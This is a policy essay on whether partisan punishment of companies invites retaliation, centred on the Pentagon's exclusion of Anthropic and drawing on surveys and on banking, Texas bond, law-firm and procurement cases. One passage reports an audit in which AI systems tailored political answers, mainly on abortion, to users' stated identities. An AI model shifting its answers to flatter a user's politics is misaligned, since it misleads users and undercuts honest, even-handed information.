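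Cunha and Ornelas, in *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, find that stronger competition for office makes it easier for parties to curb each other's wasteful spending, which supports the idea that close competition encourages restraint. They contrast this with the case where governments can issue debt, which lets an incumbent change the position its successor inherits. Punishing companies can also change what a successor inherits. If an administration drives a developer out of business, the next administration can take revenge but can't bring the developer back.

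### When a reply settles a dispute

People who suffer a breach usually want to respond, and never responding would remove the deterrent against breaches. Pozen (2014), in *Self-Help and the Separation of Powers*, describes such responses as countermeasures, a term from international law for acts that would be forbidden if their purpose were not to redress someone else's wrong. Pozen calls countermeasures inescapable and invaluable, but also prone to error, abuse and "escalating cycles of vengeance".

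His examples come from Barack Obama's fights with Congress. In January 2012 Obama appointed officials to two agencies without the Senate's approval, relying on a power to fill posts during a recess. The Senate had been holding brief formal sessions to prevent such appointments. Critics thought Obama was ignoring the Constitution's limits. The administration argued that Senate Republicans had first broken an unwritten rule by blocking qualified nominees to stop the agencies from working. Pozen suggests that many such clashes make more sense as attempts to enforce a settlement than as grabs for power, although he accepts that some measures are illegal whatever their motive. The Supreme Court later held the recess appointments invalid.

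International law limits countermeasures in ways that would be useful here. They must be proportionate to the injury, should aim at getting the wrongdoer to comply, must stop once it does, and must target the state responsible for the wrong. The last condition makes it very hard to justify answering the Anthropic ban in kind. If a Democratic president blacklisted a developer with ties to Republicans, the target would be a company that had not blacklisted anybody. Even a ban identical in scope to Trump's would be hard to describe as a remedy.

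A proportionate reply would target the officials and their powers. The new Democratic committee chairs can demand the Pentagon's records on the designation, and Congress can try to attach conditions to the department's budget or narrow the statute. The next president could reverse the exclusion and publish the internal memos. These moves would hurt the people who ordered the blacklisting politically, without using the same power again. Democrats therefore have alternatives to the equal or wider use of the power that the third premise predicts.

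Limited replies can also deter better than permanent hostility. Suppose each use of the tool draws one matching reply when the rival next takes office, after which both parties hold back again. With g still at 1 and l at 3, the δ needed to deter a party with even chances of winning is still 0.5. For a party that expects to win 70 percent of the time, the threshold drops from 0.83 to about 0.63. At 75 percent it is about 0.67, whereas the threat of permanent breakdown did not deter such a party at all. Permanent breakdown is a weak threat against a dominant party because that party also gets to use the tool, and more often than its rival, while a single reply gives it no further uses to offset the harm.

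The threat of retaliation can restrain both parties only if they agree on what counts as using the power and what counts as a matching reply, and they probably would not. The Pentagon describes its exclusion of Anthropic as a response to a contract dispute, and a court accepted that description. A Democrat who considers the exclusion political revenge will think Democrats are entitled to one reply, but a Republican who considers it an ordinary purchasing decision will see that reply as the first attack and want to answer it.

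Such mistakes do the most damage when punishment is permanent. If in each term there is a one-in-five chance that one side misreads an honest measure as a partisan attack, the first misreading comes after five terms on average, or about 20 years. A regime meant to last longer would have to survive at least one. AI oversight seems especially prone to such misreadings, since even a well-run regulator will sometimes have to act quickly against a company with political allies, on evidence it cannot publish.

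### Would voters punish their own side?

If enough voters stopped supporting a president who punished companies for their politics, g would shrink or turn into a loss. Experiments suggest that only a few would.

For *Democracy in America?* (2020), Graham and Svolik surveyed 1,691 Americans in August and September 2018, giving each person 16 choices between two candidates for a state legislature. The researchers randomly varied the candidates' party, policies and personal background. In some choices, one candidate held an undemocratic position, such as that a governor of the candidate's party should ignore unfavorable rulings by judges appointed by the other party. The participants did not know that the study was about democracy, so they had no special reason to give answers that made them look principled.

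Graham and Svolik found that taking an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. When they looked only at combinations of party and policy typical of real elections, the penalty fell to 3.5 points, which could still decide a close race. Among people who would otherwise have voted for their own party's candidate, only 13.1 percent switched to the other party's candidate to punish an undemocratic position. Democrats and Republicans behaved similarly, and both were about half as severe with their own candidates as with the other party's.

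None of the positions involved punishing a company. The nearest were a governor ruling by executive order when legislators do not cooperate, for which a candidate lost 10.5 points, and a governor prosecuting journalists who accuse him of misconduct without revealing their sources, for which a candidate lost 16.1 points. A president who blacklists a company for criticizing the government resembles both. Those figures are probably too high for his case, because participants had the offending position in front of them when they chose, and few voters will have a supply chain designation in mind on election day.

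Graham and Svolik also studied a real case, Montana's 2017 special election for the U.S. House. On the eve of the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by mail, so the researchers could compare them with those who voted after hearing the news. Moderate precincts turned against Gianforte, but strongly partisan ones did not, and he won by six points.

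Several surveys measure attitudes toward presidential power more directly. Simonovits, McCoy and Littvay (2022), in *Democratic Hypocrisy and Out-Group Threat*, asked Americans about hypothetical situations in which their own party was in or out of power. Respondents were more supportive of breaking norms when their party was in power, especially if they were strong partisans or felt threatened by the other party. The researchers named this "democratic hypocrisy".

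Littvay, McCoy and Simonovits (2024) then checked whether the pattern held under real presidents. *It's Not Just Trump* used surveys from 2006 to 2021 that asked whether a president could ever be justified in shutting down Congress. People whose party held the presidency were 15.8 points more likely to say yes. The gap was about 10 points when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress, and about 27 points when control was split. The exact sizes are uncertain because there were only seven survey years, but the wider gap under split control matters because Washington returns to divided government in January 2027.

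Littvay and colleagues also asked about 16 specific breaches of norms in August 2020, under Trump, and again in December 2021, under Biden. Average support fell by 13.6 points among Republicans and rose by 10.6 points among Democrats. Most people still rejected every item except governing by executive order, and an order or an agency decision is enough to punish an AI vendor. In *Why You Might Be a Democracy Hypocrite*, Drutman reports a similar reversal between 2019 and 2022 on whether presidents may act alone without explicit constitutional authority. Only about 27 percent of Americans supported democratic norms consistently across his surveys.

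A much larger survey is more encouraging. Holliday, Iyengar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, analyzed answers from 45,095 attentive respondents between September 2022 and October 2023. Large majorities in both parties opposed every breach of norms they were asked about. Support was highest, at 18.5 percent, for censoring media that favor the other party, the item most like punishing a company for its politics. The results differ from those of Littvay and colleagues partly because that study asked about lawful steps too, such as enlarging the Supreme Court.

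The two accounts are compatible, because people can dislike a breach and still vote for the politician who commits it if they like the alternative even less. Holliday and colleagues found that voters represented by a member of Congress who denied the 2020 election result were no more likely than others to put party loyalty above election rules and the Constitution. Those representatives had acted without much demand from their constituents, most of whom had not stopped them. A Democratic president tempted to retaliate against a developer would likewise probably lose few voters by doing so, even though few would be asking for it.

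### The belief that opponents will go first

Some voters may accept a breach because they expect the other party to commit one anyway. Braley, Lenz and Adjodah (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, found that among 1,973 Americans, people were about as willing to break democratic norms as they thought their opponents were. This correlation doesn't establish that the belief causes the willingness, because people who want to break a norm might persuade themselves that the other side is worse. The researchers therefore ran two experiments, with 2,543 and 1,848 participants, to test whether changing people's beliefs about their opponents would change their own willingness to break norms.

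Participants in the treatment group answered seven questions about the other party's commitment to democracy. After each one, they learned what that party's supporters had actually said in surveys. They then rated their opponents' willingness to break norms at 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 among people who got no feedback. They also became less willing to break norms themselves or to vote for candidates who did. According to a companion essay with the same title, *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, the exercise worked again in a study of 32,059 people, reducing antidemocratic attitudes more than any of the other 24 interventions tested.

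The exaggerated fears are well established. Pasek, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues found them in both parties (*Misperceptions about out-partisans’ democratic values may erode democracy*, 2022), and Holliday and colleagues found that people sometimes overestimated their opponents' support for a breach by four or five times.

*Subverting democracy in the name of democracy* (Bor and Mazepus, 2026) tested whether politicians can exploit such fears. Just before the 2024 election, the researchers showed 3,008 Americans a mock news article about a law that gave a state's secretary of state more power to oversee and intervene in elections. They varied which party had passed the law and whether its spokesperson defended it as protection against fraud by the other party. Support was 0.10 higher on a scale from 0 to 1 when the respondent's own party was responsible, which confirms the earlier findings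 of bias. The warning about the other party made no measurable difference. In Poland, where the researchers made 2,000 people pay closer attention to a similar story about public television, the warning raised support by only 0.04.

This is compatible with Braley and colleagues' findings. A spokesperson's claim in one article may be too weak to change what people believe about their opponents, and 44 percent of the Americans could not correctly say afterward which party had passed the law. The result still suggests that politicians will find it harder to persuade their voters to support retaliation than the deterrence models might imply.

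However, a real blacklisting is more persuasive than an accusation, and the fear it creates is harder to correct. The feedback in the experiments worked because people's fears were exaggerated, but Democrats who believe that Trump punished a company for its politics are at least partly right. Even if they learned that most Republican voters dislike such behavior, they could still expect the next Republican president to repeat it.

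*Use My Words against Me* reports experiments on politicians, who make these decisions. The experiments gave them essentially identical choices and randomly varied which party would benefit. Local politicians and state legislators were about as willing as the public to entrench their own party's power. Those who saw their opponents as especially threatening were among the most willing, as the theory of fear would predict. So were politicians in highly competitive districts, which conflicts with the repeated-game theory that close elections encourage restraint. Perhaps a politician who could lose the next election has little reason to care about the ones after it, even if the party does.

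A Democratic president who takes office in 2029 could feel the same pressure. But the party would have good reasons to hold back if it expected more close elections, and it could respond to the blacklisting without copying it. Retaliation against a Republican-aligned developer is therefore a real possibility, but not the default outcome described in the third premise. Voters are unlikely to prevent it.

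## Evidence from banks, law firms and public contracts

Other industries provide evidence of how parties have actually behaved, while game theory and surveys can only suggest how they might. The third premise predicts reciprocal escalation, in which each party answers the other in kind. Banking comes closest to this pattern. State bond sales, large law firms and everyday federal purchasing offer weaker evidence.

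### Banks and the customers they drop

In 2013 the Justice Department under Barack Obama began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that moved money for fraudulent merchants. Fraudsters soon go out of business if they cannot take money from their victims' bank accounts, so the department expected pressure on a few banks to stop many frauds. It sent more than 50 subpoenas, and in January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle a case.

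Legal businesses complained that banks were closing their accounts too. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many banks, had published a list of merchant types it associated with higher risk, which included payday lenders and gun sellers alongside Ponzi schemes. Republicans in Congress accused the administration of using fraud enforcement to cut industries it disliked off from banking. The FDIC withdrew the list in July 2014. Its inspector general later found no evidence that the agency had used the list to target banks, but some bankers had taken the list as discouragement from serving those merchants. Trump's Justice Department declared the operation over in August 2017.

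Choke Point is a poor example of partisan punishment, since the frauds were real and nobody has shown that officials targeted payday lenders for their politics. But a bank that gets a hint from its supervisor may well drop a lawful customer rather than argue, so the effects can go beyond what officials ordered. Many Republicans remembered the operation as a political attack.

Six days before Joe Biden took office in January 2021, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued its "fair access" rule. The rule told banks with more than $100 billion in assets to judge customers individually on measurable risk instead of refusing whole industries. The Biden administration soon put it on hold, according to Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025). This ordinary policy reversal hurt businesses that wanted the rule's protection,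 but it did not single out any company for its politics.

Trump went further in an executive order of August 7, 2025. According to Nelson and Moran's *Executive Order Briefing* (2025), he told regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", roughly the danger that a customer will embarrass the bank, and to make sure that clients who had lost service for political or religious reasons got it back. Agencies also had to review banks' past practices. Cahill's *New Executive Order Targets Political Discrimination in Financial Services* (2025) explains that the order covers more kinds of institution than the 2021 rule did and directs agencies to act against institutions accused of refusing service over customers' beliefs. Regulators had already begun dropping reputation risk before the order, according to Sidley's *President Trump Signs “Fair Banking” Executive Order* (2025).

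The order, published in the Federal Register as *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (2025), cites Operation Choke Point as an abuse by earlier regulators, so the White House presented the order as a response to a Democratic act. It is only partly a response in kind, because removing reputation risk takes a vague tool away from regulators of both parties. New York's financial regulator relied on the same idea in 2018 when she urged banks to reconsider their ties to the NRA. An administration interested only in revenge would have kept the tool and used it on industries that Democrats favor.

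The penalties are closer to retaliation, because they can apply to decisions that banks made years earlier, perhaps to satisfy a previous regulator. Still, most of this history is a dispute over whether banks may refuse unpopular customers, in which each party has undone the other's policy. Only the latest move is clearly punitive in part, and it penalizes the banks rather than the officials who ran Choke Point. No Democratic administration has yet had the chance to respond to it.

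AI developers have no equivalent of a bank supervisor. If Congress creates a regulator that must approve each release, developers will depend on its goodwill much as banks depend on that of their supervisors. An examiner could then influence a developer with a private remark, leaving no order for a court to review.

### Texas and its bond underwriters

Cities and school districts borrow by selling bonds, usually through an underwriter, a bank that buys the bonds and resells them to investors. Two Texas laws that took effect in September 2021 barred the state's local governments from contracting with banks that restrict business with oil and gas companies (Senate Bill 13) or firearms companies (Senate Bill 19). The laws were part of a Republican campaign against ESG, the use of environmental, social and governance criteria in finance.

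Five of the largest underwriters left the Texas market. They had underwritten about 35 percent of the debt there, Daniel Garrett of the University of Pennsylvania said in Knowledge at Wharton's *Texas Fought Against ESG. Here's What It Cost*. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup all lost market share in Texas because of the firearms law, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Red State Republicans' War on ESG Will Have Losses on Both Sides* (2022).

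Garrett and Ivan Ivanov, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, estimated what this cost borrowers in *Gas, Guns, and Governments* (2023). They compared Texas borrowers that had relied heavily on the departing banks with those that had not, before and after the laws took effect. Both groups faced the general rise in interest rates in 2022, so a gap that opened between them probably came from losing the banks. Borrowing costs for the reliant group rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points, according to Quartz's *Texas anti-ESG stance is costing municipalities millions*. Borrowers had fewer bidders, and more borrowers negotiated with a single bank instead of holding an auction.

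The two economists estimate that borrowers paid $303 million to $532 million in extra interest on about $32 billion borrowed in the first eight months, or roughly 1 to 1.7 percent of the amount borrowed. They assume that without the laws, costs for the two groups would have moved together. That could be wrong if, for example, the borrowers that used the big banks were also larger and the turbulence of 2022 hit large bond issues harder. Eight months is also a short period, and competition from other underwriters may since have lowered the cost. Some cost is still very likely, because the mechanism is simple.

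Democratic states showed little sign of responding in kind, but Republicans in other states copied the laws. Legislators had proposed or passed similar measures in 17 states, according to Brookings' *Gas, guns, and governments*. The Texas Observer recounts that Texas had adapted an earlier law against companies that boycott Israel. That law put Airbnb on a state blacklist, and legislators had to rework it after it faced constitutional problems. One party can therefore reuse this kind of law in new disputes without any provocation from the other.

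Democrats had used public contracts for political ends before Texas did. In 2019 Los Angeles required its contractors to disclose ties to the NRA. A federal judge blocked the ordinance that December, and the city repealed it. The Texas laws targeted policies that banks had adopted on their own, several of them after the Parkland shooting, so calling the laws a reply to Los Angeles would be a stretch. But large banks did face opposing demands from the two parties. Officials in New York had wanted them to reconsider serving gun groups, and Texas took away their bond business if they refused to serve gun companies.

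In *Cutting off the fiscal nose*, Backer discusses a similar law in Oklahoma and asks whether such measures are just ESG with a different ideology. The comparison is partly right, since both sides use financial power to change how companies behave. But an investor who refuses to buy oil shares is using its own money, while a state that excludes a bank is using its taxpayers' money.

The cost did little to stop the laws, probably because few voters notice a slightly higher interest rate on a school bond. The conflict eased partly because companies gave in. In June 2025, Citigroup dropped its 2018 firearms policy.

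The Texas laws closely resemble the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause in form. Both require companies that want public business to give up a policy about whom or what they will serve. Both also leave the government with fewer sellers in a market with only a few large ones. But the Texas legislature had to pass its laws, and they applied to every bank with such a policy, so neither was an executive tool aimed at one company. Another difference is that a government can often replace an AI model within months, while a school district that borrows at a higher rate may pay that rate for decades.

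### The orders against law firms

In spring 2025 Trump issued executive orders against large law firms linked to his opponents. One of the firms, Jenner & Block, had employed Andrew Weissmann, a prosecutor on the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Another, Susman Godfrey, had helped Dominion Voting Systems win a settlement from Fox News after the 2020 election, as Practice Source notes.

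The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and officials, suspended their lawyers' security clearances and required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The disclosure requirement threatened the firms' business most, because it gave any client with a federal contract a reason to hire someone else. Los Angeles had tried much the same requirement against the NRA.

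Nine law firms settled with the Trump administration, promising to change their diversity programs and do nearly $1 billion in free legal work for causes the administration supports, according to Best Law Firms' *Trump Administration Hopes to Revive Executive Orders Targeting Law Firms*. Paul Weiss was already under an executive order, which the White House withdrew after the firm pledged $40 million of free work, Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms With Trump Deals Probed by Democrats on Commerce Work* reports. The other eight, including Kirkland & Ellis, Latham & Watkins and Skadden, settled before Trump issued any order against them.

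Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued over the executive orders against them, and all four won permanent injunctions in Washington between May and June 2025. Judge Howell wrote in the first ruling, *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), that no president had ever issued such an order. In *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge John Bates found that the White House had targeted the firm because of its causes, its clients and a lawyer it once employed. Judge Richard Leon struck down the entire WilmerHale order on May 27. By the time *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) was decided, every court to consider one of the orders had blocked it in full. George W. Bush had appointed both Bates and Leon, so the rulings did not follow party lines.

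The government's best argument is that judges have traditionally left decisions about security clearances to the president. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Fights to Revive Big Law Orders After Reversal* reports that the Justice Department lawyer Abhishek Kambli also argued that courts may not stop a president from telling agencies to investigate racial discrimination in hiring. A president could properly use either power against a law firm, but neither justifies making contractors reveal who their lawyers are.

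The Justice Department moved to drop its appeals on March 2, 2026, but reversed that decision a day later. The D.C. Circuit heard the case on May 14. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* reported that the clause on security clearances looked like the government's best chance of reversing its losses. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group that had filed a brief supporting the firms, thought the judges were inclined to reject the rest of the orders. One of the three judges, Neomi Rao, voted in September to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic. A ruling that upheld only the clearance clause would resemble the split in Anthropic's litigation, in which the government did best where it could cite a specific security power.

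Democrats responded in 2025 by writing to firms that had settled, asking about work for the Commerce Department, but as the minority they could not compel a reply. Two days after the midterms, Political Wire's *Subpoenas Coming for Law Firms Who Capitulated to Trump* (2026) reported that Representative Jamie Raskin, the top Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, had warned that these firms could expect subpoenas in 2027. According to House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *After One Law Firm Reveals Being Coerced into Providing $11.8 Million* (2026), Raskin and two senators said on November 19 that one firm had disclosed being coerced into doing $11.8 million in free work for the administration, and they accused others of stonewalling.

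Demanding a firm's records is much milder than issuing an order meant to drive away its clients. The demand also has a legitimate purpose, because agencies that receive free labor can get around Congress's control of spending. Even so, Democrats are aiming part of their response at companies they describe as victims. They have good reason to ask the firms, which hold the evidence, but Raskin's use of the word "capitulated" to describe what the firms did suggests that some Democrats also want to shame them.

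Settling did not end the firms' trouble with Trump either. In July 2026 the Justice Department subpoenaed them for communications about the deals and sought to question their leaders under oath, according to Law360's *DOJ Unveils Law Firm Subpoenas In ABA Docs Bid Fight*. The department was trying to keep the American Bar Association, which had sued over the orders, from getting the messages of Boris Epshteyn, the Trump lawyer who negotiated the deals. Some firms feared that Trump would issue an order against them if they fought the subpoenas, according to press reports quoted in Techdirt's *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals* (2026).

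Of the four cases, the law firm case most resembles the blacklisting of Anthropic. In both, the same president used executive tools against named companies, cited national security and pressured federal contractors. But law firms exist partly to oppose the government in court, so punishing them also threatens other people's ability to sue. The law firms also had no contract dispute comparable to the Pentagon's with Anthropic, which makes the political motive easier to see.

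The courts have protected the four firms that sued, but their rulings did not deter the White House from taking similar action in another industry. Trump banned Anthropic from federal work eight months after the last injunction. Losing in court may have done him little harm, because the order against Paul Weiss and the threat of more orders had already produced nine settlements.

### Who wins federal contracts

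Most federal purchasing never makes the news, so studying it provides a check on conclusions drawn from cases that attracted attention because something went badly wrong. *Partisan Procurement* (Dahlström, Fazekas and Lewis, 2021) examines U.S. government contracts from 2003 to 2015 for signs of favoritism, such as contracts awarded without open competition, and compares agencies in which political appointees have more or less influence.

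Such contracts were most common in the executive departments, especially in department-wide offices, which tend to be more politicized. Only the agencies most responsive to politicians awarded more of them in battleground states. The more politicized agencies also replaced more of their suppliers after the White House changed parties, but other agencies did not.

Politicized agencies seem to favor politically useful suppliers. The evidence that they favor firms connected to the president's party is less direct, because it comes mainly from turnover among suppliers. The White House changed parties only once in those years, in January 2009, when Obama took office during a financial crisis. Every agency went through that crisis, so it cannot easily explain why only the politicized ones changed suppliers. A new president's priorities might explain it, if appointees in those agencies were quicker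 to carry them out. An agency can also have a good reason to skip open bidding, for instance when only one company makes what it needs.

The study does not show escalation. Each party might favor its own suppliers to about the same extent for decades. The study also concerns rewards more than punishments. A company that loses a contract because its rival has better connections has suffered unfairly, but officials may not have intended to hurt it.

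Political appointees had little influence over who won contracts in most agencies, and this seems to have been the safeguard. It was missing in the Anthropic case, where Hegseth made the decision himself and another appointee, Emil Michael, wrote the memo. The study also suggests that partisanship could affect AI vendors without any blacklisting. A department could quietly give its largest AI contracts to friendly developers, and their competitors would find it very hard to prove why they lost.

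### Comparing the cases

| | Answer from the other party | In kind? | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | The 2021 rule and the 2025 order | Partly | Biden's regulators put the 2021 rule on hold |
| Texas bond laws | Little sign of one | No | Companies changed their policies |
| Law firm orders | Inquiries, with subpoenas promised for 2027 | No | Courts, for the firms that sued |
| Federal purchasing | New suppliers in politicized agencies | As favoritism, without clear growth | Less influence for appointees elsewhere |

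Reciprocal escalation, strictly defined, requires the other party to take office and use the same kind of power at least as widely. Only banking comes close, so at most one of the four cases meets this test. A looser test counts any political response that burdens companies, which would add the law firm inquiries as a second case. Federal purchasing could be a third if the change of suppliers in 2009 was partisan, but there is no evidence that partisan purchasing grew from one administration to the next.

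Restraint is just as hard to count. Democrats have not replied in kind to the Texas laws or the law firm orders, but they have not held the presidency since Trump issued those orders. They held it for more than three years after the Texas laws took effect and did not exclude banks from federal business for serving oil or gun companies. That is better evidence of restraint, though they may not have wanted to exclude those banks anyway.

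In these cases, the same party punished companies again more often than the other party retaliated. Texas Republicans first targeted companies that boycotted Israel, then turned to companies' policies on energy and guns. The Trump administration targeted law firms and then an AI developer. Republican banking policy also grew broader between 2021 and 2025. If AI follows this pattern, developers have at least as much reason to fear another blacklisting before January 2029 as Democratic retaliation after that date.

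These shares do not estimate how often punishment leads to retaliation. People remember Choke Point and the law firm orders because they led to a fight, while an official who considered retaliating but decided against it usually leaves no public record. The cases are also not independent, since Trump was president for the 2021 rule, the 2025 banking order and the law firm orders. Even with four independent cases drawn at random and escalation in one, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 81 percent.

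A real estimate would need a list of every time an administration used such a power against a company with known political ties, including forgotten cases. Researchers would then have to check what happened to comparable companies on the other side after the next change of party. Contract data like those Dahlström and colleagues used could help with part of this, but they would not include threats and private hints.

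## Whether AI companies are becoming partisan targets

Democrats have not run a federal agency since January 2025, so they could not have responded to the blacklisting of Anthropic by blacklisting a company themselves, and the third premise remains untested for AI. Partial evidence comes from Republican officials' use of other tools on AI developers, from the many states where Democrats hold executive power, and from the incoming majority in Congress, which has named companies it wants to question.

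### How developers came to have a side

In July 2025 the Pentagon made agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Officials were willing to buy from all four, whatever they thought of the companies' politics.

Anthropic's image as a company of the left comes partly from its support for AI regulation and partly from Trump's posts. Some Democrats then reinforced that image. Senator Brian Schatz, for example, reacted to the ban by saying he had downloaded Claude, according to NOTUS. This small gesture suggests that choosing a chatbot had become a way to take sides.

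xAI, which is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, owes its image to its founder. Musk advised the administration until May 2025. At an Oval Office meeting that December, Trump spent hours asking Grok about his presidency and legacy, according to an official cited by Cortellessa (2026), in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*. OpenAI is harder to place. Its president, Greg Brockman, has given heavily to the main super PAC supporting Trump (a super PAC is a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections), but the company has faced questions from both parties.

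The AI industry's political groups divide over regulation more than over party. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, entered 2026 with $70 million. NOTUS reported that the group declared no strict party loyalty and promised to support candidates who prefer national AI rules to state laws. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which wants stronger safeguards and supports candidates from both parties. A candidate from either party could therefore get money from either group, depending on the candidate's position on AI regulation.

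Musk's spending was far larger and clearly partisan. *Elon Musk's empire braces for Democratic crackdown* (Basu, 2026) reports that he put at least $475 million into the midterms, nearly seven times what Leading the Future had at the start of the year, and that more than 99 percent of the traceable money went to losing candidates. About a third of the total went to Ken Paxton's failed Senate campaign in Texas. Musk has also suggested that Democratic control of the White House and Congress after 2028 would end democracy, according to *Trump vows to protect Musk, floats pre-emptive staff pardons* (Berkowitz, 2026). His AI company is therefore the developer Democrats are most likely to see as part of the opposing camp.

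The companies' products match these images only loosely. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six AI systems. Each simulated user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked about a topic such as abortion, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else, though it did not shift its answers toward conservative views. Grok adapted its answers to conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers, while OpenAI's model adapted its answers to the views of all users.

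A reluctance to discuss abortion with liberals is unexpected in a product labeled "radical left." Conservatives have some basis for complaining that AI models in general lean left, since Timoneda cites research that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quarter of a political questionnaire. But that complaint applies to almost the whole industry, so it gives no reason to single out Anthropic.

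### Rules about a model's politics

Trump addressed the wider complaint in July 2025 with an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. If a vendor breaks these principles and does not fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for the cost of removing the model.

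In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to write the principles into their contracts. It also told them to request documents such as the vendor's usage policy, and a way for users to report answers that break the rules.

This is a general rule, and much of it is reasonable. A government that uses AI to summarize public comments on a regulation should want unslanted summaries. The order left private customers free to buy whatever they like, and it let vendors meet part of the neutrality requirement through disclosure. It is less clearly even-handed, because its main example of an ideological dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion, a cause associated with the left. An official could easily read the order as a rule against left-wing bias only.

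In March 2026, a week after the ban on Anthropic, the administration released draft terms for AI contracts across the government. According to *Defining Moral Reasoning as ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Threatens America’s AI Advantage* (MacCleery, 2026), vendors would have to grant an irrevocable license for "all legal purposes" for the length of a contract, even if an agency misused the system. The draft also barred vendors from encoding "partisan or ideological judgments", much as the July order had. Laura MacCleery, an advocate at the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS, considers the terms an attempt to make every vendor give up the position that Anthropic had defended.

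The terms would have applied to Anthropic's competitors too, so they were less like punishment than the ban was. A customer can also reasonably worry that a supplier will withdraw permission halfway through a project. But officials drafted the terms during a fight with one company whose objections they knew in detail. A defense official's need to use a tool in any lawful operation does not obviously apply to an agency that wants help answering letters.

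The vagueness of "partisan or ideological judgments" may matter more than the phrase's origin. If a Democratic administration kept the neutrality rule and tested each model by asking about abortion, Grok would be one of the first products in trouble, based on Timoneda's evidence. Timoneda compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one accommodated conservative users on abortion but no longer accommodated liberal ones.

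Grok would have broken the rule only if its developer had meant to produce that pattern. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a pattern comes from training, from instructions added later or from a filter. Officials would therefore be largely free to find intent at a company they dislike and an accident at one they favor. A Democratic president who wanted to punish Musk could use Trump's own rule and describe the decision as routine enforcement.

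### Investigations of chatbots and their makers

In July 2025, Missouri's Republican attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because some chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey presented this as consumer protection, on the theory that the companies advertised neutral information but did not provide it.

Bailey was objecting to a low rating for a president of his own party. A company that lies about its product can deserve an investigation, but a ranking of presidents is an opinion. It is hard to imagine him sending the same letters over a chatbot that ranked Joe Biden last. His demand did far less harm to the companies than a federal ban would, but it was more directly connected to political speech than anything in the Pentagon's case against Anthropic.

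The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry has a better justification. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

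The commission's inquiry covers OpenAI as well as Anthropic, which counts against a partisan reading. If the commission wanted to continue Trump's quarrel with Anthropic, it had no reason to investigate a competitor whose president finances Trump's allies. The inquiry could still become partisan, for example if both companies had made similar misleading promises and only Anthropic was penalized.

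Democratic officials have investigated AI companies too. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI after Grok produced sexualized images of real people without their consent. The investigation concerned a single company, whose owner, Elon Musk, is a leading opponent of Bonta's party. But the harm had nothing to do with Musk's opinions, and attorneys general from both parties pressed xAI over the same images.

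An earlier case in California is harder to defend. In October 2024 the state's Coastal Commission, whose voting members were Democratic appointees, voted six to four against an Air Force plan for more SpaceX launches from Vandenberg base. Commissioners raised environmental and legal concerns, but some also cited Musk's political statements. SpaceX sued, alleging retaliation for his speech. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, sided with Musk.

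The vote undermines the claim that only Republicans let a business owner's politics affect official decisions. It came 16 months before the treatment of Anthropic, so it was not a response to that, and SpaceX did not yet own an AI developer. Newsom defended SpaceX even though its owner was campaigning for Trump at the time.

### What Democrats have said about the ban and about Grok

Most of the Democrats who criticized the blacklisting sounded like defenders of business. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona called it "anti-business" and complained that it destroyed predictability. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia told NOTUS that Trump and Hegseth were attacking private property. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia criticized the Pentagon for politicizing the government's use of AI.

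This is only modest evidence against the third premise, because a party that is courting an industry has good reason to avoid threatening it. The same politicians could see a Republican-aligned developer differently once they no longer need to prove they are friendly to business. Kelly's promise to address the problem in the annual defense bill matters more than the language he used, because a legal limit, like the one Liccardo proposed, would remain in place after the party stopped courting the industry.

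Grok has drawn complaints that a future administration could use as grounds to exclude it from federal use. In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the Pentagon's agreement with xAI, citing Grok's antisemitic posts that summer. Early in 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to stop agencies from using the chatbot, citing its sexualized images. These objections concern the product and would make sense whoever owned it.

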